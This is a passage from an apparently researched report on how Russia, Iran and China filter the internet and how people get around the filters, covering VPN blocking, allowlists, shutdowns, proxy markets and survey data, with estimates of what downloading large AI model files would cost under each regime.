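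The war also led Russia to block all QUIC traffic to foreign servers, whatever the site, from around 26 February 2022. TSPU recognised QUIC by the length and version number of the first packet, then blocked the connection for seven minutes. Heitmann and colleagues concluded from forum posts and traffic statistics that Russia probably lifted the blanket block in June 2022, and that by July 2023 at the latest it was decrypting the first packet and blocking by site name, at least nine months before China did. In spring 2026 they tested 100,000 popular domains and found that TSPU blocked the same 2,644 over QUIC as over ordinary encrypted connections.

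By early 2023 the Kremlin had begun to realize how many people used VPNs, and TSPU started to block VPN protocols themselves. Users reported mass disruption of OpenVPN in May 2023 and of OpenVPN and WireGuard, another common protocol, that August. IKEv2 and IPsec, two protocols popular with businesses, stopped working soon afterwards. General-purpose foreign services such as Windscribe became unreliable. But emigrant Russian programmers built new VPNs to beat the filter, and usually released an update soon after each block.

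Roskomnadzor also quickly blocked encryption that would have hidden site names. The network company Cloudflare switched on encrypted opening messages for its customers in October 2024. On 5 November TSPU began dropping connections that used them, and thousands of sites that relied on Cloudflare stopped opening in Russia. Roskomnadzor said the technology violated Russian law.

### Foreign downloads that stop after a few kilobytes

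Developers responded to protocol blocking with newer protocols that disguise VPN traffic. The best known, VLESS, can make a VPN connection look like a visit to an ordinary encrypted website. Mediazona found that late-2025 reports of Roskomnadzor blocking VLESS were exaggerated, since most VPN companies got around the restrictions by issuing new settings.

A filter that cannot tell a disguised VPN from a website can still interfere with traffic based on which server it comes from. In June 2025 users described a new kind of interference, mostly on mobile networks. A connection to a foreign data centre opens normally, then freezes once the server has sent about 15 to 20 kilobytes. The affected companies included Amazon, Cloudflare, Oracle and the European hosts Hetzner and OVH. ACF's engineers saw the same thing on their own connections. Ordinary web browsing freezes too, so TSPU does not need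 to identify a VPN to disrupt it.

This is a form of throttling, the deliberate slowing of traffic, but it works more like a size limit. Twenty kilobytes is enough to set up an encrypted connection and load a little text, but far too little for a video. A 100-gigabyte file of model weights is five million times that limit, so the measure would stop an ordinary download of weights from an affected server almost at once, along with most other uses of that server.

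The freezing is uneven. In late November 2026 the measurement project Red Atlas found connections breaking off in one part of the mobile network of MTS, a large operator, including connections to some servers that carry Apple and Microsoft sites. Tests in another part of the MTS network and on the rival MegaFon showed no such problem.

### Penalties, and 469 blocked services

In 2025 the authorities also turned to administrative measures. The antimonopoly agency issued its first fine for advertising a VPN in January, and Kolomychenko dates a ban on VPN advertisements to the middle of the year. VPN use also became an aggravating circumstance for some crimes. Since September 2025 people in Russia have faced fines for intentionally searching for "extremist" material, including through a VPN, though owning or using a VPN is still not an offence in itself. Officials also gave Roskomnadzor a target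 of blocking VPNs with 92% effectiveness by 2030.

Roskomnadzor confirmed that it had blocked 469 VPN services by February 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026), the agency had also been blocking the three most popular VPN protocols since December.

Meanwhile, the state was also restricting messengers. In August 2025 it blocked voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, saying this would stop scam calls and the recruitment of Russians for sabotage and terrorism. On 10 February 2026 Roskomnadzor announced wider restrictions on Telegram for breaking Russian law and failing to protect personal data. This time it had TSPU, which recognises the app by its traffic, so changing IP addresses no longer helped Telegram much, and interest in VPNs rose again.

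### The April order to Russian platforms

On 30 March 2026 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, met more than twenty large internet companies, including the search company Yandex, the social network VK and the state-owned bank Sberbank. He told them to start refusing users who connect through VPNs on 15 April. A participant told the news agency TASS that companies that didn't comply could lose their place on the allowlists of services that keep working during mobile internet shutdowns (bne IntelliNews' *Russia orders major websites to block VPN traffic from April 15* (2026)). They also risked losing their accreditation as IT companies.

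The order required companies that Russians use every day to detect VPN use. In a manual, the ministry told them to compare each visitor's IP address with lists of Russian and blacklisted addresses. The company's app would then contact one Russian and one foreign server and compare the results, which could reveal a VPN that carried only foreign traffic. A later stage would cover desktop computers. To spare remote workers, companies were to keep an allowlist of corporate VPNs, check whether people used them during working hours, and in doubtful cases compare the user's GPS position with that of the nearest mobile mast.

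Mediazona expected limited results, because iPhone apps can learn little about VPN use and Android lets users exclude particular apps from a VPN. Users can also switch the VPN off to use online banking. That is inconvenient and cuts off access to anything banned, so the order mainly made it harder to leave a VPN on all day.

At a separate meeting, the minister also demanded that mobile operators charge customers who used more than 15 gigabytes of foreign data a month, starting on 1 May. The BBC's Russian service reported a price of 150 roubles for each extra gigabyte. At that price, a 100-gigabyte model file would have cost 12,750 roubles to download over a mobile connection. The authorities then postponed the charge, according to *Минцифры вновь обсуждает введение лимита на зарубежный интернет-трафик* (Sergeeva, 2026).

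### Summer and autumn 2026

In the summer the government banned Russian hosting companies from serving VPNs. A VPN with an entry server inside Russia makes its users' traffic look domestic, which would defeat any charge or limit on foreign traffic. The authorities also plan to register people caught running VPNs on Russian servers and bar them from signing a hosting contract for a year.

Russia stepped up its blocking of foreign servers in early August, when users of Amnezia, Paper VPN and other services reported failures. VPNLab's *Why VPNs in Russia now go down by whole hosting subnets* (2026) says Roskomnadzor has since blocked ranges of 256 or more neighbouring addresses at a time, so an operator can no longer avoid a block by moving to the next address at the same host. VPNLab reviews VPNs for a living, and the October reports it relies on come from a Telegram channel that named no services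 and gave no figures. Other accounts are consistent with its claim, however. Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that one VPN company replaced eight servers in five days in late September, and that two others said they had lost every foreign server.

Russia is blocking whole ranges of IP addresses, as it did in 2018, which risks cutting off every other customer in those ranges. It now targets hosts that VPN companies favour, and TSPU applies the block everywhere at once without waiting for internet providers.

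On 27 October the Russian edition of Forbes reported that the digital ministry was also considering sending all foreign traffic through TSPU and capping how much each user may consume. The cap would apparently cover both home and mobile connections, and the ministry would enforce it with its own equipment instead of relying on operators' billing. The idea could become part of a draft law to reform the telecoms industry. The ministry said it was still examining the proposals and that it was too early to say which would survive.

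A cap on foreign traffic makes sense against VPNs because most of their servers are abroad, so everything a user does through one, including visits to Russian sites, counts as foreign traffic. According to Kommersant's *Forbes* (2026), an expert at the digital-rights group RKS Global estimated that circumvention tools account for a significant share of Russians' foreign traffic. But experts doubted that anybody can separate foreign from domestic traffic in real time. A Russian site may load its fonts or videos from abroad, and data between two Russian addresses sometimes travels through other countries. In Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs*, the digital-rights lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan says it is also unclear what would count as foreign, which services would be exempt, and whether users who exceed the cap would pay more, get slower service or lose their connection.

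Each time developers made VPNs harder to recognise, the filter relied on a cruder signal. It moved from protocols to the reputation of data centres, and the proposed cap would count only the volume of traffic, regardless of content or server. The cap would also be the measure best suited to stopping large files, since disguising the traffic doesn't make a model's weights smaller.

The blocking sped up again in November. Antipov (2026), in *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки*, summarises a study of about 1.3 million chat messages that VPN server administrators wrote over 15 months. On 5 November one administrator lost 19 addresses in a minute and another lost three quarters of his servers. Some new addresses lasted about three minutes. Many servers came back on 7 November and failed again a day later. One administrator's first server ran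 for more than a year, the next two for about 40 days each, and the fourth for four days.

The study covers only one community of professionals, who write more when something breaks, and includes no network measurements. Its biggest spike in complaints, on 15 August, apparently came from a cooling failure at a foreign data centre. News also came in November that Roskomnadzor had finished developing a machine-learning traffic filter, but no direct evidence links it to the faster blocking.

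### Which steps evasion explains

The state's effort to stop people evading its blocks best explains the TSPU boxes. Roskomnadzor had publicly failed to enforce a court order, and the 2019 law gave it the equipment it had lacked to recognise a service by its traffic. The official reason, protection against foreign threats, fits other parts of the law better, such as a national DNS system and central control over routing. Evasion also explains the 2017 law and most measures against VPNs since 2023. The hosting ban is an especially clear case because it closes a way around a limit on foreign traffic that the state has not yet imposed.

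Russia blocked Facebook and independent news sites in 2022 because of what they carried about the invasion of Ukraine, and it would have done so whether or not anybody was evading the older blocks. The new bans then created most of the demand for VPNs that the state has been fighting since. Russia moved quickly down the enforcement-need slope after it banned things that tens of millions of people used every day, and a ban on something few people want would create much less pressure to escalate. Officials also cite the war as the reason for the mobile internet shutdowns, which they attribute to Ukrainian drones.

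The messenger restrictions have more to do with Max, a state-backed app built by VK, than with phone fraud. Putin signed the decree behind Max in June 2025. Two months later Russia began blocking calls on rival apps, and in September the government said that every new phone must come with Max installed. Schools and housing managers had to move their messages to it. By February 2026 Max had 77.5 million monthly users, compared with 95.7 million for Telegram and 80.3 million for WhatsApp. Phone fraud is a real problem in Russia, but it doesn't explain why the state needed a particular replacement. Durov calls the campaign against Telegram an attempt to force people onto an app built for surveillance. The Warsaw institute OSW takes a broader view in *Wielki rosyjski firewall* (2025), whose subtitle describes a final reckoning with the free internet.

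Elections affect the timing of blocking. Before the parliamentary vote of September 2021, Navalny's team released an app that recommended candidates likely to beat the ruling party's. TSPU blocked the app's servers and the team kept moving them, but Roskomnadzor often found a new one within minutes. Apple and Google withdrew the app on the eve of the vote. After the September 2026 election, the chairman of the VPN Guild, an industry group, said the new wave of blocking was expected, but that the pressure had begun in early August and some services had noticed no change. The vote cannot explain why blocking was even faster in November.

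## What happens when only approved connections are allowed?

The filters in China and Russia mostly have to recognise a VPN before they can block it. An allowlist blocks every server that is not on it, so a new VPN fails on its first day even if no official knows it exists. With an allowlist, a slow censor keeps lawful sites offline instead of letting banned ones through.

The main remaining way out is to relay traffic through something on the approved list. *A Month of Iran's Internet*, by Filterwatch, which monitors Iranian censorship, found that some advanced users were doing this through approved address ranges, but that most people lack the knowledge and tools. Iranians, who have long called a VPN a *filter-shekan* (filter-breaker), began asking in January 2026 for a *melli-shekan*, a breaker of the national network.

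The Great Firewall's filter on fully encrypted traffic was a small-scale version of allowing only approved connections. In 2026 Iran applied that approach to a country of roughly 90 million people.

### Iran's domestic network

Iran had spent years building the National Information Network (NIN), a domestic network that can carry Iranian websites, banking, government services and messaging apps when the country's links abroad are down. The Supreme Council of Cyberspace, Iran's top internet regulator, approved the network's master design in September 2020, according to Iran HRM, a human rights group. The council later issued a decree that prohibits VPNs and pushes users towards domestic platforms, which the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) says are easier to control.

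Iran's government can also cut the links abroad with little help from private companies. A single state company runs the national backbone and the international connections, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Iran's internet is back, until it isn't*. Index on Censorship explains that the allowlist works because the network separates local from foreign traffic. When the government switches the allowlist on, most people can reach only local sites, while a small approved group keeps full access.

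Before 2026, the government had used this power for days or weeks at a time. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists a 12-day near-total shutdown during the protests of November 2019, shorter and more local cuts in autumn 2022, and another near-total shutdown during the war with Israel in June 2025.

### The January blackout

Protests over prices and the currency's collapse began in Tehran on 28 December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 January the authorities cut almost all connections, including most of the NIN, so people lost banking and government services too. The Internet Society recorded traffic near zero and found that even the main Iranian news agencies' sites were unreachable. IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, sends test messages to networks around the world and counts the replies. Its *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the response from Iran fell to 3%.

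Iran's foreign minister justified the shutdown by citing "terrorist operations" from abroad, according to Modern Ghana's *Inside Iran’s new two-tier internet access, as blackout drags on*. Human Rights Watch, however, says security forces killed thousands of protesters and bystanders within two days while the country was offline.

When connections began to return on 17 January, the authorities kept the foreign internet blocked by default and approved particular services. Filterwatch's list of approved services includes Google, Bing, Gmail, Outlook, Google Maps, the Apple and Google app stores, PlayStation, ChatGPT and GitHub. Anyone can upload files to GitHub, so approving the site means approving whatever its users put there. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X were reachable only through circumvention tools, most of which had stopped working in the first days. By 27 January more VPNs were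 connecting again, but Kentik, an internet traffic analysis company, estimated that traffic was still only about 25% of its level before the shutdown.

Some merchants could get unfiltered access at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce. They had to show a business card, register their device's IP address and sign a promise not to misuse the privilege. The connection worked only in designated parts of the building.

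### The wartime cutoff

In February Iran's government approved a ten-year strategy for defending its networks. According to Filterwatch's *The Digital Frontline* (2026), the strategy requires the state to be able to disconnect the domestic network from the rest of the world. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the authorities cut the network off from the outside. Traffic on the three main operators dropped sharply at about 07:06 UTC and was close to zero by 11:47.

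This time the NIN kept running. News agencies quickly published a list of "essential websites" that covered most daily needs: search engines, maps, translation, video, app downloads, government portals and four domestic messaging apps. Iran's networks also kept announcing their addresses to the rest of the internet, so the country was still physically connected and the authorities were choosing whose traffic to drop. IODA's probes again got replies from only about 3%, and the reply rate had not recovered two months later. SBS's *'An old move'* put access to the global internet at roughly 1% of its pre-war level.

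The cutoff lasted about 88 days. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House, calls it the longest nationwide shutdown in the survey's 16 years. The government described it as a military necessity. The cutoff did not stop hackers from taking two news agencies offline in the first hours of the war, or from using a prayer-times app with more than 30 million installs to send soldiers messages urging them to surrender. But those attacks came too early to show much about whether the cutoff prevented later ones.

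### Who kept access, and at what price

Senior officials had "white" SIM cards, which connect to the global internet without filtering. During the shutdown the government also gave the cards to people in some other professions. In March its spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, confirmed that access was going to people "who can better deliver the message".

*Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026), by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, followed 97 verified X accounts based in the country. During the January blackout, 64 of them published 1,368 posts in ten days. Between 28 February and 23 April, 90 of them published 40,591. The accounts belonged to news organisations, academics, members of parliament, including at least one politician who had publicly criticised filtering, and obscure users who mostly repeated official positions. The researchers started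 from a list of accounts already suspected of privileged access, so the sample describes how some approved users behaved but can't be used to estimate how many there were.

The second route was a commercial service called Internet Pro. Reports of it appeared on 25 February, three days before the war. The SIM card cost 2,178,000 tomans, and data cost 8,000 tomans per gigabyte, or 40,000 for sites that are normally blocked. The first offer was limited to 500 users.

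Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026) describes how people qualified. An applicant needed a business, an operating licence or a commercial card. The operator checked that the applicant's national ID matched the SIM card's owner and asked for documents such as a business licence. Some merchants also had to apply in person at the Chamber of Commerce. Approved customers accepted responsibility for their use and connected through a specific IP address, often a permanent one, which made their activity easy to trace. Their access was still limited. Three customers of the largest mobile operator said in April that WhatsApp worked, because of "business needs", but Telegram did not.

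By May, Internet Pro cost five times as much as ordinary service, according to Vesteinsson, and subscribers had to consent to surveillance. Filterwatch saw little sign that operators checked whether customers used it for business, so anyone with a licence and enough money could probably get it.

Unfiltered access also leaked from inside the system. On 2 March, Telegram channels that sell VPNs began advertising a dialling code that let customers of the same operator buy unfiltered data for about 40,000 tomans per gigabyte. Documents obtained by Filterwatch link the code to an internal project for approved users. The operator disabled the code after the leak but reportedly continued the project with new ones.

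Everyone else depended on a black market. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026) draws on interviews with ten business owners, technicians and users in Iran. From the second week of the war, sellers offered custom connection settings at 4 million to 7 million rials per gigabyte, 40 to 70 times the pre-war price of circumvention, which was around 100,000 rials. At those prices, a 100-gigabyte model file would have cost 40 million to 70 million tomans to download (ten rials make a toman). On Internet Pro, the same download would have cost about 4 million tomans at the higher rate, plus the SIM card.

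### The partial return

On 14 April the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, set out the government's plans in a newspaper article that used terms such as "internet sovereignty". Filterwatch read the article as a declaration that the general public would permanently lose the global internet. But on 12 May President Masoud Pezeshkian created a committee under his first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, and on 25 May it voted nine to two to restore access to the conditions of early January. Four opponents of the committee, including a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, went to court, which suspended the committee the next day, but the reconnection went ahead.

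Iran's connectivity recovered faster than its traffic. NetBlocks, which tracks whether devices can connect, put Iran at about 86% of its earlier level, while Kentik, which measures how much data moves, put it at about 40% (Associated Press, *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown*, 2026). IODA, which sends test messages to check whether networks can be reached, also began getting far more replies on 26 May. Traffic then rose more slowly, from 39% of its level before 8 January early on 27 May to about 60% on 29 May.

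Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) argues that the gap was deliberate, and that the authorities reopened the international gateways, a change that automated monitors detect, while limiting bandwidth and interfering with modern protocols. The head of the state infrastructure company said traffic needed several days to recover after such a long disruption. The steady rise that week fits his explanation, but the complaints continued afterward. In late June, Habibinia's *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (2026) reported that speeds had fallen further and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN. In August, users told Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, that for days only Internet Pro customers could connect properly, at about ten times the usual cost.

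By September the authorities had officially restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Vesti.az. Many foreign platforms were still blocked. Aref was now arguing that filtering weakened the state's security by pushing people onto circumvention tools that the state could not oversee.

Others in the government wanted tighter restrictions. RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* reported on 3 September that lawmakers had received a new draft bill to restrict access. *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (Galestan, 2026) reported that a parliamentary committee was reviewing tighter controls at the end of October. Galestan writes for an exiled opposition group but cites the Tehran newspaper Etemad. On 1 December another opposition outlet still described service as restricted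 and more expensive (Novak, 2026, *Iran's Internet*). Iran therefore ended the year with something close to its old blocklist for most people, a paid tier above it, and a tested procedure for returning to the allowlist.

### Russia's lists for mobile shutdowns

Russia applies its allowlist to mobile networks during shutdowns and usually leaves wired connections alone. The shutdowns became common in 2025, and officials attribute them to Ukrainian drones, which can use a mobile network to navigate or send back video. *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (Kolomychenko, 2025) also links the restrictions to efforts to stop drones. Cutting off mobile data also disables taxi apps, shops and deliveries, so in August 2025 the digital ministry and the operators agreed to keep essential services running (Meduza's *Russia prepares ‘white list’ of essential services to keep online*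 (2025)). They also arranged to keep cash machines connected.

The first list appeared that September. According to Global Voices' *Inside-net* (2025), it included Yandex's services, the Ozon and Wildberries marketplaces, the classified-ads site Avito, the video site Rutube, the Mir payment system, the online voting system, maps and two large supermarket groups. It also included Max and VK. In April 2026 the ministry added an online cinema, a Russian alternative to Wikipedia and the channel of Vladimir Solovyov, a pro-government television host, according to Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov’s channel to ‘white list’* (2026).

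The ministry starts from a ranking of the most popular Russian sites. The minister, Maksut Shadayev, promised that the list would include "all resources needed for life" (Interfax's *Russia's Digital Ministry to weekly update list of sites* (2025)). Federal and regional authorities can propose additions, and the security agencies must approve them. Nizhny Novgorod applied to add its regional services portal and its transport card, according to the news site www1.ru (2025). Businesses complain that the selection is opaque, and in October 2026 the ministry was drafting a single set of rules, RB.RU reported. The threat of losing a place on the list helped the ministry press companies into turning away VPN users in the spring.

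By 12 November the list had more than 900 services, and Shadayev said it was close to its technical limit because mobile operators could not handle an endless list (Kommersant). The ministry also plans to make commercial data centres reserve 10% of their space and power for listed services, even if they have to remove existing customers, according to the radio station Business FM.

Users reported that listed sites failed during the shutdowns around Victory Day in May 2026. Some unapproved sites also got through because they used the same hosting companies as listed services. When an unlisted site shares an address with an approved one, the filter lets both through, which is the reverse of overblocking on a blocklist. In August, after finding banned content and VPN advertisements among the sites that stayed online, the ministry began asking hosts to separate the addresses of listed services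 from the rest (Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026)).

*Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that Amnezia, a VPN provider with an interest in the subject, counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. Most shutdowns last from a few hours to three days, but some have lasted much longer. Moscow had restrictions for 19 days in March, and officials in Ulyanovsk region have said that restrictions in parts of the region will continue until the war ends.

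The drone explanation is plausible for a measure that leaves Wi-Fi working, as the ministry promised for central Moscow during two international summits in late October (Antoniuk (2026), in *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits*). It is less convincing as a limit on when the government can use shutdowns, because a law passed in February 2026 lets the Federal Security Service order them after a presidential decree. Vesteinsson argues that this lets Putin shut down the internet for any reason.

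### Why neither state has kept it in place for everyone

Domestic substitutes make an allowlist bearable. Iran is the clearest example, because it tried a cutoff both with and without them. In January it took down most of its domestic network, the NIN, and began restoring service after nine days. From 28 February it left the NIN running and kept the cutoff in place for 88 days. War also gave the government a stronger justification, so the substitutes were probably not the only reason the second cutoff lasted longer. Russia has long had its own search engine, social network and marketplaces. A country whose banks, shops and offices run on foreign cloud services would have to replace those services first or approve so many foreign addresses that the allowlist would block very little.

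Substitutes could not support Iran's whole economy, however. Officials counted about 10 million people whose jobs depend on the internet, and one estimate put the direct losses from the wartime cutoff at $30 million to $40 million a day. The policy was also unpopular. In a survey the president's office published to defend the reconnection, only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions as they were. The government had an interest in that result, but the nine-to-two vote suggests that much of the leadership no longer supported the restrictions either. A possible truce gave the leadership an opportunity to back down.

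Russia has not yet applied the strictest form of allowlisting to home and office connections. A list of 900 services covers most of what a person needs on a phone for a few days, but companies also use foreign suppliers, software updates and cloud services. The ministry is already near the limit of what mobile operators can handle. North Korea keeps nearly everyone on a domestic network, but it never gave its population access to the global internet.

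Governments also exempt some users to keep businesses working, and these exemptions could weaken a weight ban. Iran gave better connections to companies, researchers, journalists and officials. Companies and researchers are also the people most likely to want model weights and to own hardware that can run them. An allowlist cannot stop an approved user from downloading a file and passing it on. In Iran, that user could have shared it over the domestic network, which the government kept running.

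## How much gets through the filters?

According to surveys, a few percent of people in China, more than a third in Russia and about four in five in Iran get around national filters. These figures are not enough to tell whether a determined person can get through. That depends on which tools work at the time, what they cost and how much the person knows.

### How many people in China get past the firewall

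The best population estimates for China are more than a decade old. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Center estimated in 2010 that no more than 3% of internet users in heavily filtered countries used circumvention tools. In a 2015 survey by the political scientist Margaret Roberts, about 5% of urban residents in China said they had got around the Great Firewall. Five percent of the country's billion or more internet users would be at least 50 million people.

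The current share may well be higher, because foreign AI services have given people a new reason to get past the firewall. It is hard to measure because police can fine people for evading the firewall, so some of those asked will deny it.

The evidence on how people get through is much better. For *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people who regularly bypass the firewall, between October 2024 and January 2025. Airports are underground services that sell proxy subscriptions. (The name probably comes from the paper-plane logo of Shadowsocks, a popular proxy tool.) Respondents could name several methods. About 55% used an airport, and 55% ran their own proxy server. Cloudflare's free Warp service was third, at 15.5%.

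The survey covered only people who already evaded the firewall, so these percentages don't measure what share of the population does. A group trusted by circumvention users posted it on X, on Telegram and on a specialist GitHub forum. China blocks X and Telegram, so people who never evade the firewall were unlikely to see it. The respondents were also unusually skilled, since running a proxy means renting a server abroad and configuring it. Habib and colleagues don't expect their recruitment to have exaggerated the popularity of airports. It may have understated it, because less technical users would find an airport much easier to use than a server of their own.

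### What an airport subscription buys

Habib and colleagues found 3,431 active airport websites by searching Telegram advertising channels and scanning web domains. They consider this the minimum number of airports, though one operator may keep several sites in case the authorities block some. People in the business told them that several hundred operators were working in China.

Respondents who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month, compared with $4.60 for those who ran their own servers. In a random sample of 100 airports, the median monthly plan provided 500 gigabytes for $4.27, and the median price across all plans was $16 per terabyte. At that price, bringing in a 100-gigabyte model file would cost about $1.60.

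The researchers subscribed to 35 airports (paid proxy services) and tested them from Beijing, Guangzhou and Shanghai. Every hour for a week in April 2025, they downloaded a 50-megabyte file from abroad, both through the airports and over an ordinary connection. The median speed was 132 megabits per second through the airports and 64 over the ordinary connection. In the slowest hour of the day, the speeds fell to 72 and 7. At the airports' median speed, a 100-gigabyte file would take less than two hours to download. The test favoured responsive servers, which proxy apps recommend to users. Even so, 15% of the measurements were below 1 megabit per second, mostly at a few bad airports.

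The speed of airports probably comes from how they cross the border. About 92% of the entry servers, to which customers connect, were in mainland China. Almost all the exit servers were elsewhere, most often in Hong Kong, the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. Operators say leased private lines connect the two, which would avoid the firewall and the congestion it causes. The researchers could not see the link between the servers, but the speeds fit the operators' account. This design also lets operators replace a blocked exit server without customers having to change anything. But the design depends on the leased lines that the authorities began cutting in April 2026, a year after these tests, so the speeds may have fallen since.

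Many airports also censor their customers. In August 2025 Habib and colleagues tried to open 368 sites through 15 airports that were still working. Only two of the airports let everything through, and 198 of the sites failed on at least one. Twelve airports blocked sites connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, and nine blocked news sites. Eight blocked some Chinese sites, probably to keep Chinese companies and the government from learning the addresses of the airports' exit servers.

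Habib and colleagues suggest that some operators share the government's politics and that others hope to attract less police attention. Many customers may not mind, because they mainly want Netflix, ChatGPT and other popular services. So people who get past the firewall don't necessarily reach uncensored news.

### What people do with free access

The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested how much people want uncensored news in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They followed about 1,800 students at universities in Beijing for 18 months and gave a randomly chosen group free access to a tool that got past the firewall. Nearly half of that group never used it. Those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites, and free access alone had no noticeable effect on students' political views.

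Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news, for example through newsletters and quizzes with small cash prizes. These students kept reading it after the encouragement ended. They learned more about events that China censors, and became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. They passed some of this knowledge on to their roommates, but the effect was small.

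Low demand for foreign news was therefore partly habit, and a few months of encouragement could change it. Chen and Yang calculated that without that encouragement, China's censorship could survive even if many more citizens got free access. Their subjects were young, educated and living in the capital, so demand in the general population is probably even lower.

### Censorship as friction

Roberts offers a general explanation for this behaviour in her 2018 book *Censored*. A government can frighten people away from information, bury it under distractions, or add friction, which means making it slower, more expensive or more troublesome to reach. People who badly want a blocked site put up with the friction, and most others settle for something easier.

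Friction has political advantages for a government. It leaves most users alone, so it provokes less anger than arrests, and people often can't tell a censored page from a slow one. It also separates the minority who read foreign news from the wider public they might otherwise influence.

App stores are a simple source of friction. GreatFire, a group that tracks Chinese censorship, found that Apple's Chinese store lacked 66 of the world's 108 most downloaded apps, according to Batke and Edelson. None of the global top ten worked in China without circumvention, because the store lacked five and the firewall blocked the other five.

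Batke and Edelson also describe how more than half a million Americans joined the Chinese app RedNote in two days in January 2025 to protest against a planned US ban on TikTok. Many Chinese users welcomed them warmly. Yet Chinese users have not gone to Instagram in large numbers to look for the same contact, although a VPN would let them. On RedNote they could meet the Americans without extra effort, because they already had the app.

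The theory also implies that friction works badly on people who already know and value what the government blocks. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Roberts examined China's blocking of Instagram in September 2014, during the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. Millions of Chinese users got VPNs in response, which also gave them access to everything else the firewall blocked. Many joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. People with no previous interest in politics began reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia and following Chinese activists.

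A crisis can have the same effect as a sudden block. Keng-Chi Chang, Hobbs, Roberts and Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld found in a 2022 paper that more people in China got around the firewall to use Twitter and read Wikipedia during the lockdown that began in Wuhan in January 2020. These people looked for news about the virus, but they also read about unrelated subjects that the government had censored for years.

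Demand was strong in both cases because Instagram users had built up a habit over years and people in lockdown suddenly and urgently wanted news. A government that blocks a service before it becomes popular doesn't have to overcome an established habit, which is one reason China's early bans worked better than Russia's later ones.

### What polls and downloads show in Russia

The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 23% of respondents used a VPN in early 2022, according to Re: Russia's April 2026 analysis *The Second War with Telegram*. The figure stayed at around 25% until 2024, even though Russia blocked Instagram and Facebook in March 2022. Re: Russia attributes this to many users and publishers moving to Telegram, which still worked without a VPN. Telegram's daily reach rose from 23% of the population to 47% by the end of 2023.

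VPN use in Russia rose sharply only after the authorities began to slow YouTube in 2024. Levada found that 36% of respondents used VPNs in early 2025, and the same share did in March 2026. Levada Center's *Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN* (2025) reports that users were more likely to be young, educated, well off and critical of the government.

These polls probably miss many VPN users. The 2026 surveys took place during an official campaign against VPNs, which would have discouraged honest answers. Re: Russia therefore raises its own estimate to at least 45% of adults, though that figure depends on a judgement about how many people hide their use. Based on Levada's data, it puts the share among people aged 18 to 40 at 55–60%. Kolomychenko reports that in a separate Russian Field poll in April 2026, more than half of those aged 18 to 45 admitted to using a VPN.

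VPN downloads rose much faster than the VPN use reported in polls. Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026) puts downloads from Google's app store at 14 times the level of a year earlier. But when a VPN stops working, its user may install several others in a week, so the 9.2 million downloads could come from far fewer people. The count leaves out iPhones and apps installed from outside Google's store.

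At the end of 2025, Russia's five most popular VPN apps had 7.3 million active users between them, whereas Levada's 36% implies roughly 40 million users in all. Most VPN users must therefore have used smaller services or private servers, which makes filtering harder because blocking any one service cuts off only a small share of users.

Many users also depend on someone else's technical skills. TechRadar's *Kremlin's war on the global web* describes an August 2026 study by RKS Global and Witness RC that found families sharing one VPN account. Some people had formed cooperatives of dozens of members, whose fees paid for a server.

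### What happens after each block

New blocks in Russia have usually reduced use sharply at first, after which it stabilised and sometimes grew again, according to Re: Russia. For example, Russian platforms gained viewers while the authorities were slowing YouTube in 2024 and 2025, but some of those viewers have since gone back. In the first half of 2026, YouTube users in Russia watched for an average of 99 minutes a day, 24% more than before, according to The Moscow Times' *Россияне вопреки блокировкам стали на четверть больше смотреть YouTube* (2026). The site had been unreachable without a VPN since February. Viewing on Rutube, its state-approved competitor, fell to 41 minutes.

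The YouTube figure is an average per user, so it doesn't show that the audience grew. Part of the increase could come from casual viewers giving up, which would raise the average among those who stay, although the researchers' experts credit YouTube's better content and recommendations.

Telegram has not recovered in the same way. OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) says Telegram's user numbers fell only slightly in the first quarter of 2026, while the authorities were still tightening restrictions. The authorities blocked it almost completely in early April. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reports that Telegram's daily reach fell by 50% between January and May, while Instagram and Discord, which Russia also blocks, gained users. Antipov's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026) gives similar falls of 49%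 for Telegram and 43% for WhatsApp.

Telegram was still losing its news audience in July. Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026) found that 13% of respondents got news from Telegram channels, down 15 points since February. The share who got news from channels on Max, the state-backed messenger, had also reached 13%.

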